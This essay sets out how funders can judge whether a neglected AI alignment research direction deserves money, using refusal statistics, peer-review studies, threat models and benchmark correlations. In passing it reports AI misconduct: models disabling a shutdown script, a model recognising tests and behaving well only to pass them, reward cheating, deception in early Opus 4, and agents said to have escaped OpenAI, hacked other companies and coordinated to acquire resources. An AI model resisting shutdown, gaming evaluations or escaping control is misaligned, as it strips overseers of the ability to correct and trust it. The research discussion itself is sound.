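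Yudkowsky also describes a case where a lack of existing research turned out to mean little. Standard light therapy had not cured his wife's winter depression, and he could find no study of much brighter light. He hung more than a hundred LED bulbs around their home, and the depression mostly went away. This was one patient without a control group, but the reasoning was sound. Medical researchers compete for publications and grants, so the lack of a study was only weak evidence that the idea would fail, and a test was affordable. He warns, though, that anyone can invent a story about why a system is inadequate, and that people do this far too readily.

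### Finding the cause of the neglect

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, often look for neglected problems. Some of them argue that neglect is good news only when its cause is independent of the problem's relevance and tractability. In the example, such a cause would have kept people away from good and bad directions alike, so the probability stays at 20 percent and the easy work may still be available.

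Future generations are fairly clearly neglected because they can't vote or pay, no matter how easy it is to help them. On this argument, forecasting and international cooperation are less promising, because academics would win recognition for solving these problems, so if they remain neglected, they are probably intractable. But that inference seems too quick, because it is itself efficient-market reasoning, and academic rewards may favour publishable theories over methods that governments can use.

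Neglect can also sustain itself, because failing at a problem few people have heard of looks like a personal mistake, whereas a career spent failing to solve climate change can still be respectable. Someone who does not mind looking mistaken may have an advantage in a neglected direction, though it is easy to underestimate how much one cares about status.

The reason a direction is neglected also affects how long it needs funding. If people ignore it because the danger seems remote, they may start working on it on their own once the danger is visible, so short-term funding may be enough. If they ignore it because it falls between two academic disciplines and helps nobody's career in either, it may need funding for as long as the work continues.

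The simplest way to find the cause is to ask the people who declined. Suppose that each evaluator's 0.3 consists of a one-half chance of having looked at the direction while free to take it up, and a 0.6 chance of then taking it up if it was good. The funder can ask all five which of them were in that position. Assuming again that they judged independently and never take up bad directions, the answers have a large effect:

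| Evaluators who looked and could have acted | Chance that the direction is good |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 20% |
| 1 of 5 | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 4% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.3% |

Two informed refusals to work on a direction are about as strong evidence against it as five unexplained ones. A few phone calls to ask people why they declined can therefore either remove the case against the direction or make it much stronger.

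The funder should ask each person who declined what they read, whose opinion they heard before deciding, and what would have changed their mind. If three of them relied on the same colleague's opinion, they count as one evaluator, and the funder should call the colleague. "It wasn't a fit for us" may be a polite way of saying that the idea was bad, so it makes sense to ask whether they would have wanted somebody else to pay for it. A specific objection, such as that the method needs data nobody can collect, is more useful than any count of refusals because the funder can check whether it is true.

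### Whether reviewers mark down novel work

Advocates of a neglected direction often say that reviewers rejected it because it was too new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), at a US medical school that had invited research ideas on endocrine diseases. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. The experimenters measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its medical keywords had never appeared together in the published literature.

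A straight-line estimate, using the 689 pairs for which the experimenters had details about the applicants, put the most novel proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The relationship was not really a straight line, because scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth.

The experiment does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty, and nobody knew the proposals' true quality. They argue that reviewers misunderstand ideas outside the existing paradigm, but concede that very novel work may have worse prospects on average.

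The evidence that specialists are harsher is firmer. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators, and because assignment was random, this effect is causal. Specialists probably give lower scores because they notice more problems. They also seemed better at distinguishing among the best proposals, so a funder should still consult them, but should compare a specialist's score with the scores that person gives to other work close to their field.

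Later studies don't support the idea of a general bias against novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted 32 percent of manuscripts on average, and they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no statistical association between an application's novelty and its success at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder.

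Risk may hurt a project's chances of funding more than novelty does. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 grant periods at the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. It measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and whether the results were unusually disruptive. Depending on the measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points below those of the safest tenth. More novel grants were renewed more often. The data cover only projects that had already won one grant, and Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty for risk would be larger among all applicants.

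These results may differ because journals judge finished work, whereas Boudreau's evaluators judged ideas. Researchers with surprising results can show them to a sceptic. A neglected alignment direction usually has few results to show, so it is closer to the medical school's proposals, though we can't estimate the size of the penalty from a single competition in another field. If the penalty halved each evaluator's chance of taking up a good direction, from 0.3 to 0.15, five independent refusals would lower the probability that the direction is good from 20 to 10 percent, instead of to 4. Even with a bias this strong, rejection would still be evidence against the direction, though weaker evidence.

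Some funders try to correct for the bias by looking for proposals that divide reviewers. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how scientists value reviewers' scores, explains that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so they do badly when an agency averages the scores. This suggests that one enthusiastic reviewer may have seen something the others missed. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal.

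Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. One rule picked papers whose highest score stood far above the next highest, after adjusting for the average. Each rule could pick a number of papers equal to 10 percent of those the conference accepted. Measured by later citations, this rule did about as well as a lottery, and its picks ranked 7.75 percentile points below the papers with the best average scores. These averages don't rule out that lone supporters find more of the rare breakthroughs, and Wang had no citation records for about three in ten of the rejected papers. Still, for a funder without other information, a rejected proposal with a high average score is a better bet than one with a single strong supporter.

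### The one funder who says yes

A funder considering a direction that everyone else has declined may just be the most optimistic person to have considered it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous even when everybody has good intentions. If any one of several people can start a project, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, and that person has often overestimated its value.

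In their model, N people each estimate the value V of a project with an independent random error, and each goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that an error is below x. For a grant, V is the good it does minus what the best alternative would do, so a harmless but mediocre project has a negative value. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder makes the grant by mistake 16 percent of the time. With five funders the chance that somebody does is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. None of them is biased, and each is as careful as the single funder was.

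Funders can correct for this by requiring more than a positive estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of projects are also normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1, two funders do best when each acts only on estimates above 0.54. With four funders, the threshold rises to about 1. Auction bidders make a similar correction when they bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning means that everyone else valued it less.

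This correction and the earlier Bayesian update use the same evidence. The higher threshold allows for the possibility that everyone else would decline. A funder who has already cut the probability from 20 to 4 percent because five people declined should not also raise the threshold for those five. Both effects are weaker when funders share beliefs. If five funders make the same errors, they are no more likely than one to produce a wild overestimate, and their refusals are no more informative than one refusal.

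Funders can also share their reasoning, or agree to follow a majority vote. Voting works well in the model because one person's large error can't decide the outcome. One objection is that mavericks made many important advances against the wishes of their contemporaries, and a vote would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group already biased against independent action. If alignment funders mark down very novel proposals, as the medical researchers seem to have done, a vote among them would preserve that error.

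The opposite problem arises when a project needs every funder's agreement. If funders make their pledges conditional on one another's, the most pessimistic funder has a veto. The same model then predicts too few grants, so each funder should be slower to refuse.

A lone funder can reasonably take more chances when the possible loss is small. A mistaken grant for a harmless six-month study wastes some money and a few people's time, whereas publishing a dangerous result affects everyone and can't be undone. In either case, the funder should tell the others about the plan before paying and ask what they know. The best reason to go ahead alone is that the others lacked a relevant fact, such as an unpublished result, or that a constraint kept them from acting. A funder who has the same facts and freedom as the others but a higher estimate has probably overestimated the grant's value, as the model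 predicts.

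## Whether success would change anything

A funder can sometimes turn down a research direction without judging whether its researchers will succeed, by assuming they succeed completely and asking what would change. To matter, the result has to apply to the AI systems in use when the danger arises, developers have to adopt it, and it has to prevent a harm that would otherwise have happened. If any of these is very unlikely, the direction deserves low investment, however good the research is.

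### The chain as arithmetic

The earlier estimate for a test of hidden goals put the value of adoption at 20 units, which left two of these steps out of sight. Suppose that averting the harm is worth 100 units. There is a 50 percent chance that the test still works on the systems that matter, and a 40 percent chance that those systems would cause the harm if nobody tested them. Multiplying 100 by both gives the 20 units. With the chances of success and adoption from before, and the 60 percent chance that nobody else would have produced the test in time, the full chain is

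0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 100 × 0.60 = 0.6 units

The best alternative grant yields 0.5 units. Halving any step halves the total, so how far each guess could be from the truth matters more than how small it is.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Value of the grant over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test works | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| It applies to the systems that matter | 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.06 to 1.1 |
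| A major developer adopts it | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| The harm would otherwise have happened | 0.40 | 0.05 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 1.2 |

The funder should look at whether the test applies and whether the harm is likely before considering whether the test works, which specialists will want to discuss. If the chance that the test applies or the chance of harm is really 0.05, then even if the test were certain to work, the grant would be worth only 0.3 units, less than the alternative. But at the bottom of the range for adoption, a test that was certain to work would make the grant worth 1.8 units.

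Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps went well. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of future system. The test works only on the kind that would cause the harm 10 percent of the time, and the other kind would cause it 70 percent of the time. The average is still 40 percent, but the chance that the test applies and is needed is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent, instead of the 20 percent that the average would give. The grant is then worth 0.15 units. Using the average is an easy mistake to make in alignment, because the systems that are hardest to test may also be the most dangerous.

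Advocates can also make the opposite mistake and leave out a route by which the research could help. Some researchers build "model organisms", AI models they train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this work is valuable even when it doesn't show how to fix the problem, because it produces evidence that might persuade others to invest. The funder should add the value of such a second route, without counting the same averted harm twice.

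### Results for the wrong kind of AI

Some research concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) describes work on the danger from AI that learns as the human brain does. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is different from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and more powerful. Much of the work on LLMs may not apply to the dangerous systems if he is right, and his own work may not apply if those systems turn out to be LLMs. Success in his research is less likely to change anything because nobody has built a brain-like system yet, but how much less likely depends on a forecast of which kind of AI will become dangerous.

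A result may not even carry over from one use of an LLM to another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of an extra stage of training on documents about alignment or misalignment. This stage changed the model's behaviour in tests that resembled the documents, but researchers could not distinguish the model from one without the extra stage when it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks. More reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, had a larger effect than the documents did. Since developers increasingly sell agents, success on tests that resemble the documents is weak evidence of a useful result.

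Results can also come too late to be used. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, and argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to yield benefits in the next 6 to 12 months. If that forecast is right, a five-year research programme is worth very little unless AI greatly speeds it up.

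### Methods that cost too much

Developers may ignore a method that works if it makes their models slower, weaker or harder to train. One example is the attempt to build neural networks designed from the start to be understandable. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports some progress on such networks but no sign that they will become efficient enough for the most capable models. Google DeepMind also expects that methods that use a model's internals to steer its training would need to be very successful before a developer changed its standard training systems to use them. These methods also have to beat the simpler option of improving the training data.

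Probes, at the other extreme, are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, for example. They need little extra computation because they reuse what the model has already computed. The team warns, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it."

But developers' budgets for safety can change. A reader's comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* quotes Buck Shlegeris as saying that he spends most of his time on measures companies could take on a low budget, and on getting them to raise that budget a little. A law or a serious accident might raise it much more. An expensive method can therefore be worth having in reserve, but its advocate should be able to say what would lead a developer to pay for it.

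### Failures that are unlikely or easy to fix

The DeepMind team investigated why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A research direction based only on that behaviour would have solved a problem that one sentence in the prompt could fix. However, some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resisted after the same change.

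Even real failures may no longer need much human research. Anthropic had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, and the agents' best methods substantially reduced those failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse on the same benchmarks. A grant for a year of human work may therefore prevent little harm if someone has already defined the failure and can measure it.

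*Alignment will happen by default* makes a broader argument of this kind. It argues that models that cheat to get a reward will admit, when asked, that they cheated and that it was wrong, so developers can use the models to police themselves. If that continues, much of alignment research is aimed at harms that would not happen even without it. Hubinger replies that developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem. When current models misbehave, they do so openly, often in their written reasoning, and people can still check their work. More capable models may hide their misbehavior or produce work that people can't check.

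This disagreement is about the threat model, an account of what kind of AI system would cause the harm and how. A direction can be essential under one threat model and a waste of money under another.

### Soares on popular work that misses the problem

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most of the field's person-hours were not aimed at the problem he expected to kill everyone, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks an AI system's abilities will at some point generalise far beyond its training, while its good behaviour will not. He compares this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who invented birth control. Much of what people can now do came from culture rather than genes. If an AI system similarly gains abilities outside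 its training, further training may not correct it quickly enough.

His objections to particular plans follow from this. One plan is to train a second AI system to report what the first one knows. If the second system's abilities don't grow, it may no longer understand the first system's concepts after the turn. If they grow as fast as the first system's, somebody has to keep the second system honest through the same turn, which is the original problem. Another plan is to train AI to be truthful. He similarly argues that anyone who could keep a very capable system aimed at truthfulness could probably aim it at other things too, and that nobody knows how to do either.

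Soares was equally doubtful about work on image classifiers that ask for help when a picture is ambiguous. He thought it worth doing but saw little connection to the hard problem. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on it, answered that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for now, and that practical experiments would produce the next theoretical insights. That is a reasonable bet, but it adds another uncertain step between the work and a solution to the hard problem.

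Soares doubts John Wentworth's idea that different minds share a common format for concepts, but he welcomes work on it because success would solve a large part of the problem. He would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent ideas like that. If each idea had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. In terms of the chain, he would accept a low probability of success in exchange for a high probability that the result matters, and he thinks most researchers have chosen the reverse.

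His case has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the sharp left turn, which he mostly takes as given in this essay, and he warns that his short accounts of other people's plans may misrepresent them. Second, even the work he favours might be too slow. He expected directions like those of some MIRI-supported theorists to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He makes an exception for interpretability, which he thinks deserves more effort, though its researchers should aim higher.

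### DeepMind's case for measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, once aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal. It had also cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that each will match a concept people can recognise.

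Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity from a few features, but nobody could say how accurate they had to be. They then tried autoencoders on a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. The tests included kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, such as tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe, which can draw on all of the model's activity at a given point, was nearly perfect. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple baselines could match autoencoders on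 several uses. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders useful for exploring a model, but suspected that the field had over-invested in them.

The team now chooses an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and a "proxy task" on current models that measures progress towards it. A proxy task is good enough only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. The team allows exploratory work but aims to check after about two weeks whether it has been productive.

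Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment rate had dropped to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

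The strongest argument for this approach is that researchers easily fool themselves. Without a test that they can fail, they may spend years on a direction whose success would change nothing, as the DeepMind team thinks it partly did. Nobody can test a method on future systems, so the best evidence that it will apply to them is that it works on the most similar systems we have now. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

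One reader objected that reasoning from theories of change steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be for. The same objection applies to this whole check, which would give a low score to any direction whose benefits nobody can foresee. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines selects for methods that do so, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. The Newton example doesn't help a funder much in choosing between directions, because most research with no foreseeable use does not turn out like Newton's.

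### What each view predicts

If the DeepMind team is right, dangerous behaviour should first appear in mild forms that researchers can study, and methods that work on one generation of models should often help with the next. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming. Soares's threat model makes fewer predictions. He wrote that it did not imply people would get much more advance evidence than they already had in 2022, so good behaviour from present AI models would not refute it.

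Some later events fit the DeepMind view. Researchers had predicted for years that models would notice when they were being tested. When a model did so to a serious degree, researchers could measure the problem and partly correct it. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says that early versions of the company's Opus 4 model had record rates of deception. The researcher wrote a worried internal memo about this in 2025 but later concluded that the company could manage such problems while scaling up reinforcement learning.

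Other events fit it less well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. So measurable progress on alignment did not prevent serious failures in a less controlled setting. But these were LLM agents, and people could investigate what they had done, as the DeepMind team would expect. OpenAI's result on extra training documents is a small example of good behaviour failing to generalise, which is what Soares worries about, but researchers found it with the kind of measurement Nanda recommends.

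None of this should change a funder's view much. Suppose a funder thinks Soares's threat model has a 30 percent chance of being right, and that manageable problems in present models had a 90 percent chance of appearing if he is wrong and a 70 percent chance if he is right. Seeing those problems lowers the 30 percent only to 25 percent. A review of the dispute, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, suggests that people disagree partly because they imagine different systems, some learning mostly on their own and others under close supervision. Funders can watch which kind of system developers build as training methods change.

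### Scoring a direction under several threat models

A funder who can't settle the dispute should calculate how much risk each threat model contributes and how much of that risk the direction would remove. Hubinger's essay gives one set of figures. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent from a model's initial training on text, 10 to 15 percent from misaligned personas that reinforcement learning brings out, and 20 to 25 percent from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1 to 5 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, removing a tenth of the risk from initial training would now reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, while removing a tenth of the risk from long tasks would reduce it by 2.25. A direction that matters only for initial training would therefore need to remove 7.5 times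 as large a share of its risk to reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as one that addresses only long tasks.

These figures already include the chance that each threat model is correct. When an estimate instead assumes the threat model is correct, the funder has to multiply it by the chance that it is. Suppose catastrophe is 80 percent likely if there is a sharp left turn and 10 percent likely if problems appear gradually. A funder who gives the sharp left turn a 20 percent chance then faces a 16 percent risk from it and an 8 percent risk from gradual problems, so the less likely threat model accounts for two thirds of the total risk.

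Suppose $1 million could go to one of three directions. Theoretical work would reduce only the risk from a sharp left turn, by 0.1 percent. Monitoring would reduce only the risk from gradual problems, by 0.5 percent. Ambitious interpretability would reduce both, the first by 0.06 percent and the second by 0.35 percent.

| Chance of a sharp left turn | Theory | Monitoring | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
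| 10% | 8 | 45 | 36 |
| 20% | 16 | 40 | 38 |
| 40% | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| 60% | 48 | 20 | 43 |

*Reduction in the chance of catastrophe, in units of one in 100,000.*

If the sharp left turn has a 20 percent probability, theory should score 16. An advocate who treats the sharp left turn as certain gives theory 80, and a funder who considers only the more likely threat model gives it zero. At 40 percent, that funder would choose monitoring, the worst of the three directions. Interpretability is the best choice from about 24 to 52 percent, although some other direction would beat it under either threat model alone.

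The funder therefore doesn't need a precise probability for the sharp left turn. With these numbers, theory deserves to lose this grant at any probability below about 52 percent, so an estimate of 20 percent could be off by a factor of two without changing the decision. The decision is more sensitive to how much risk theory would remove. If $1 million removed 0.3 percent of the risk from a sharp left turn instead of 0.1 percent, theory would be the best choice even at 20 percent.

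## Whether mainstream machine learning will do the work anyway

Paying for a result is a poor use of money if somebody else is about to produce it, even if the result would prevent serious harm. AI companies lose customers when their models invent facts or ignore instructions, and academics can publish methods that correct these faults. Safety work that also improves products therefore seems to need no charitable money. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers first developed RLHF for safety, but that it also makes models much more helpful. Companies now have their own reasons to pay for it.

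Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, draws a rule for researchers from this. His example is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs that somebody has designed to fool it. Improving it tends to make image classifiers worse on ordinary pictures. If it instead became the best way to raise their general performance, he argues, mainstream researchers would flood in, and safety researchers should then work on something else. (Such work might also speed up AI, which is a separate objection.)

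Companies also pay for things that customers want but that don't make a model more capable in general. A funder therefore has to ask whether more capable models will be safer in the relevant way without special effort, and also whether other people have a reason to work on the problem. The answers can differ. In 2022, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated a list of open problems from one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and noted how general progress would affect each. Five of them were:

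| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Effect of general progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to seeking power | 3 | 3 | 2 | Probably harmful |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 | 2 | Little evidence that it helps |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Helpful |
| Automated research in moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Helpful |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Barely helpful |

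General progress in machine learning barely helps with adversarial robustness, which many people work on. It does help with moral decision-making, which only a handful of people were studying. The ratings are too coarse to rank these problems, since all five get the top score for importance, but they show why a funder needs to know both how much general progress helps with a problem and how many people work on it.

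### The "Safetywashing" test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out by measurement which safety problems shrink as models become more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, or standard tests, of general abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differed most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

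Cᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ wⱼ

This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 sets of scores. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the order is the same, −100 percent if it is reversed, and around zero if the rankings are unrelated. They counted anything below 40 percent as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation may measure little besides capability.

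| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used to study the supervision of superhuman AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting automated attempts to get round safeguards | TAP | −43% |
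| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety. They advise researchers to shift from problems that larger models will probably solve to those that persist or get worse as models grow. By this test, a funder in 2024 could have relied on mainstream machine learning to improve models' knowledge of ethics, but not to reduce sycophancy.

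These figures are out of date, because the models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, date from 2024 or earlier. The method also has weaknesses that testing newer models would not fix. It compares rankings, so a safety score that rose only from 10 to 20 percent between the weakest model and the strongest could still have a 100 percent correlation with capability. The developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training. In that case, the correlation partly results from safety research and would be a bad reason to stop funding it.

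The result can also depend on how one measures a property. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration directly, by the gap between confidence and accuracy, its correlation with accuracy was 20 percent. With the Brier score, another common measure, the correlation was 95.5 percent. The Brier score adds a penalty for uncertainty to the penalty for bad calibration. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time has a penalty of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time has a penalty of 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a better score.

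### Later tests

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, though they had to exclude eight from the main analysis. Like Ren and colleagues, they found that some safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, tracked capability. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

They also found that benchmarks for the same safety topic often disagreed. Correlations between tests of bias, for example, were frequently close to zero or negative. A funder who used only one bias test could conclude that ordinary progress takes care of bias, when another test would suggest the opposite. The format of the benchmarks' questions and scoring was a better predictor of which ones agreed than their topic was. Desai and colleagues warn that such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are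 badly made, because a topic such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models as agents and measured capability by averaging two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios among 21 models. With 40 models the second correlation was −0.16, and the data were not enough to show whether the relationship had really changed. Small samples can be very misleading here. The correlation between two of the safety scores was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

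The study's most useful result for a funder is that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who developed them. Among models from the same developer, capability and safety had no consistent relationship. The study can't establish the cause, and its knowledge tests may miss some abilities that agents need. But the pattern suggests that safety depends more on each developer's choices than on capability alone. If so, a funder should spend less time on correlations between capability and safety and more on companies' incentives.

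A high correlation between benchmark scores and capability is still a good reason to question a topic's advocates. If scores on several benchmarks for the topic rise with capability, and the strongest models score close to the maximum, an advocate should be able to name a failure that a more capable model would still have.

### What companies work on

Delaney, Guest and Williams, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them. Three were about honesty, although Hendrycks and Woodside had expected it to become less neglected soon, and one was about model organisms, the deliberately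 misbehaving models described earlier. None were about safety when several AI systems interact, or about control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. They predicted continued neglect of three categories:

- **Model organisms.** The research could alarm the public, and it could make a company more liable if it shows that the company knew of a danger.
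- **Multi-agent safety.** When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say which company is responsible.
- **Safety by design.** This means replacing today's methods with ones that are safer from the start, which is a long way from any current product.

These predictions help in deciding whom to ask, but they don't show that a direction needs money. Google DeepMind had already done relevant work on interactions between AI systems, which the search missed. The UK government had put £59 million into one kind of safety by design, so low investment by companies did not mean low investment overall. Anthropic has since published work on model organisms, which Delaney and colleagues had said was possible. Its researchers' interests seem to have mattered more than the incentives.

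More recent counts also find that research is concentrated in a few topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, almost all from machine learning and language-processing venues. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. According to the study, the catastrophic risks used to justify the field are almost absent from these papers. That finding depends on how one classifies the papers, because a paper on interpretability may be meant to prevent a catastrophe without mentioning one.

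*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint about companies, that profit and a concern with existential risk have drawn their researchers away from the harms of products already in use. Only about 4 percent of five leading companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 percent of those from six universities. No paper from either group covered addiction to AI systems or the relationships people form with them. *Brainrot* (2026), which searched companies' documentation of their models, likewise argues that AI safety overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills.

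Keyword searches like these can miss papers, but the gap makes sense. A company profits from making its model more reliable, whereas evidence that the model is addictive may drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. The argument that others will do the work is therefore weakest for research that could produce bad news about a product.

All these counts cover only public work, as does Arb Research's *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025*, which lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Lennart Finke, in *how much of ai labs research is safety*, found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen. But one reader pointed out that he had missed many posts on the company's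 separate alignment blog, and another pointed out that AI companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of a company's effort goes to safety.

### What the grant is still worth

Even when others will probably do the work, a grant can be worth making because it brings the result sooner and insures against their never doing it. Suppose that a funder is concerned with the next ten years and can deliver a result in year 1, which would give nine years of use. Without the grant, others would deliver the same result in year 3 with a chance of 80 percent, and otherwise never. They would therefore provide 0.8 × 7, or 5.6, years of use on average. The grant adds

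9 − 5.6 = 3.4 years

which is 38 percent of its face value. The two-year head start provides 1.6 of the 3.4 years. The other 1.8 come from the one-in-five chance that nobody else would have done the work.

More generally, if others deliver in year t with probability p, the grant keeps this share of its face value:

1 − p × (10 − t) / 9

| Chance that others deliver | In year 2 | In year 3 | In year 6 |
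|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 29% | 38% | 64% |
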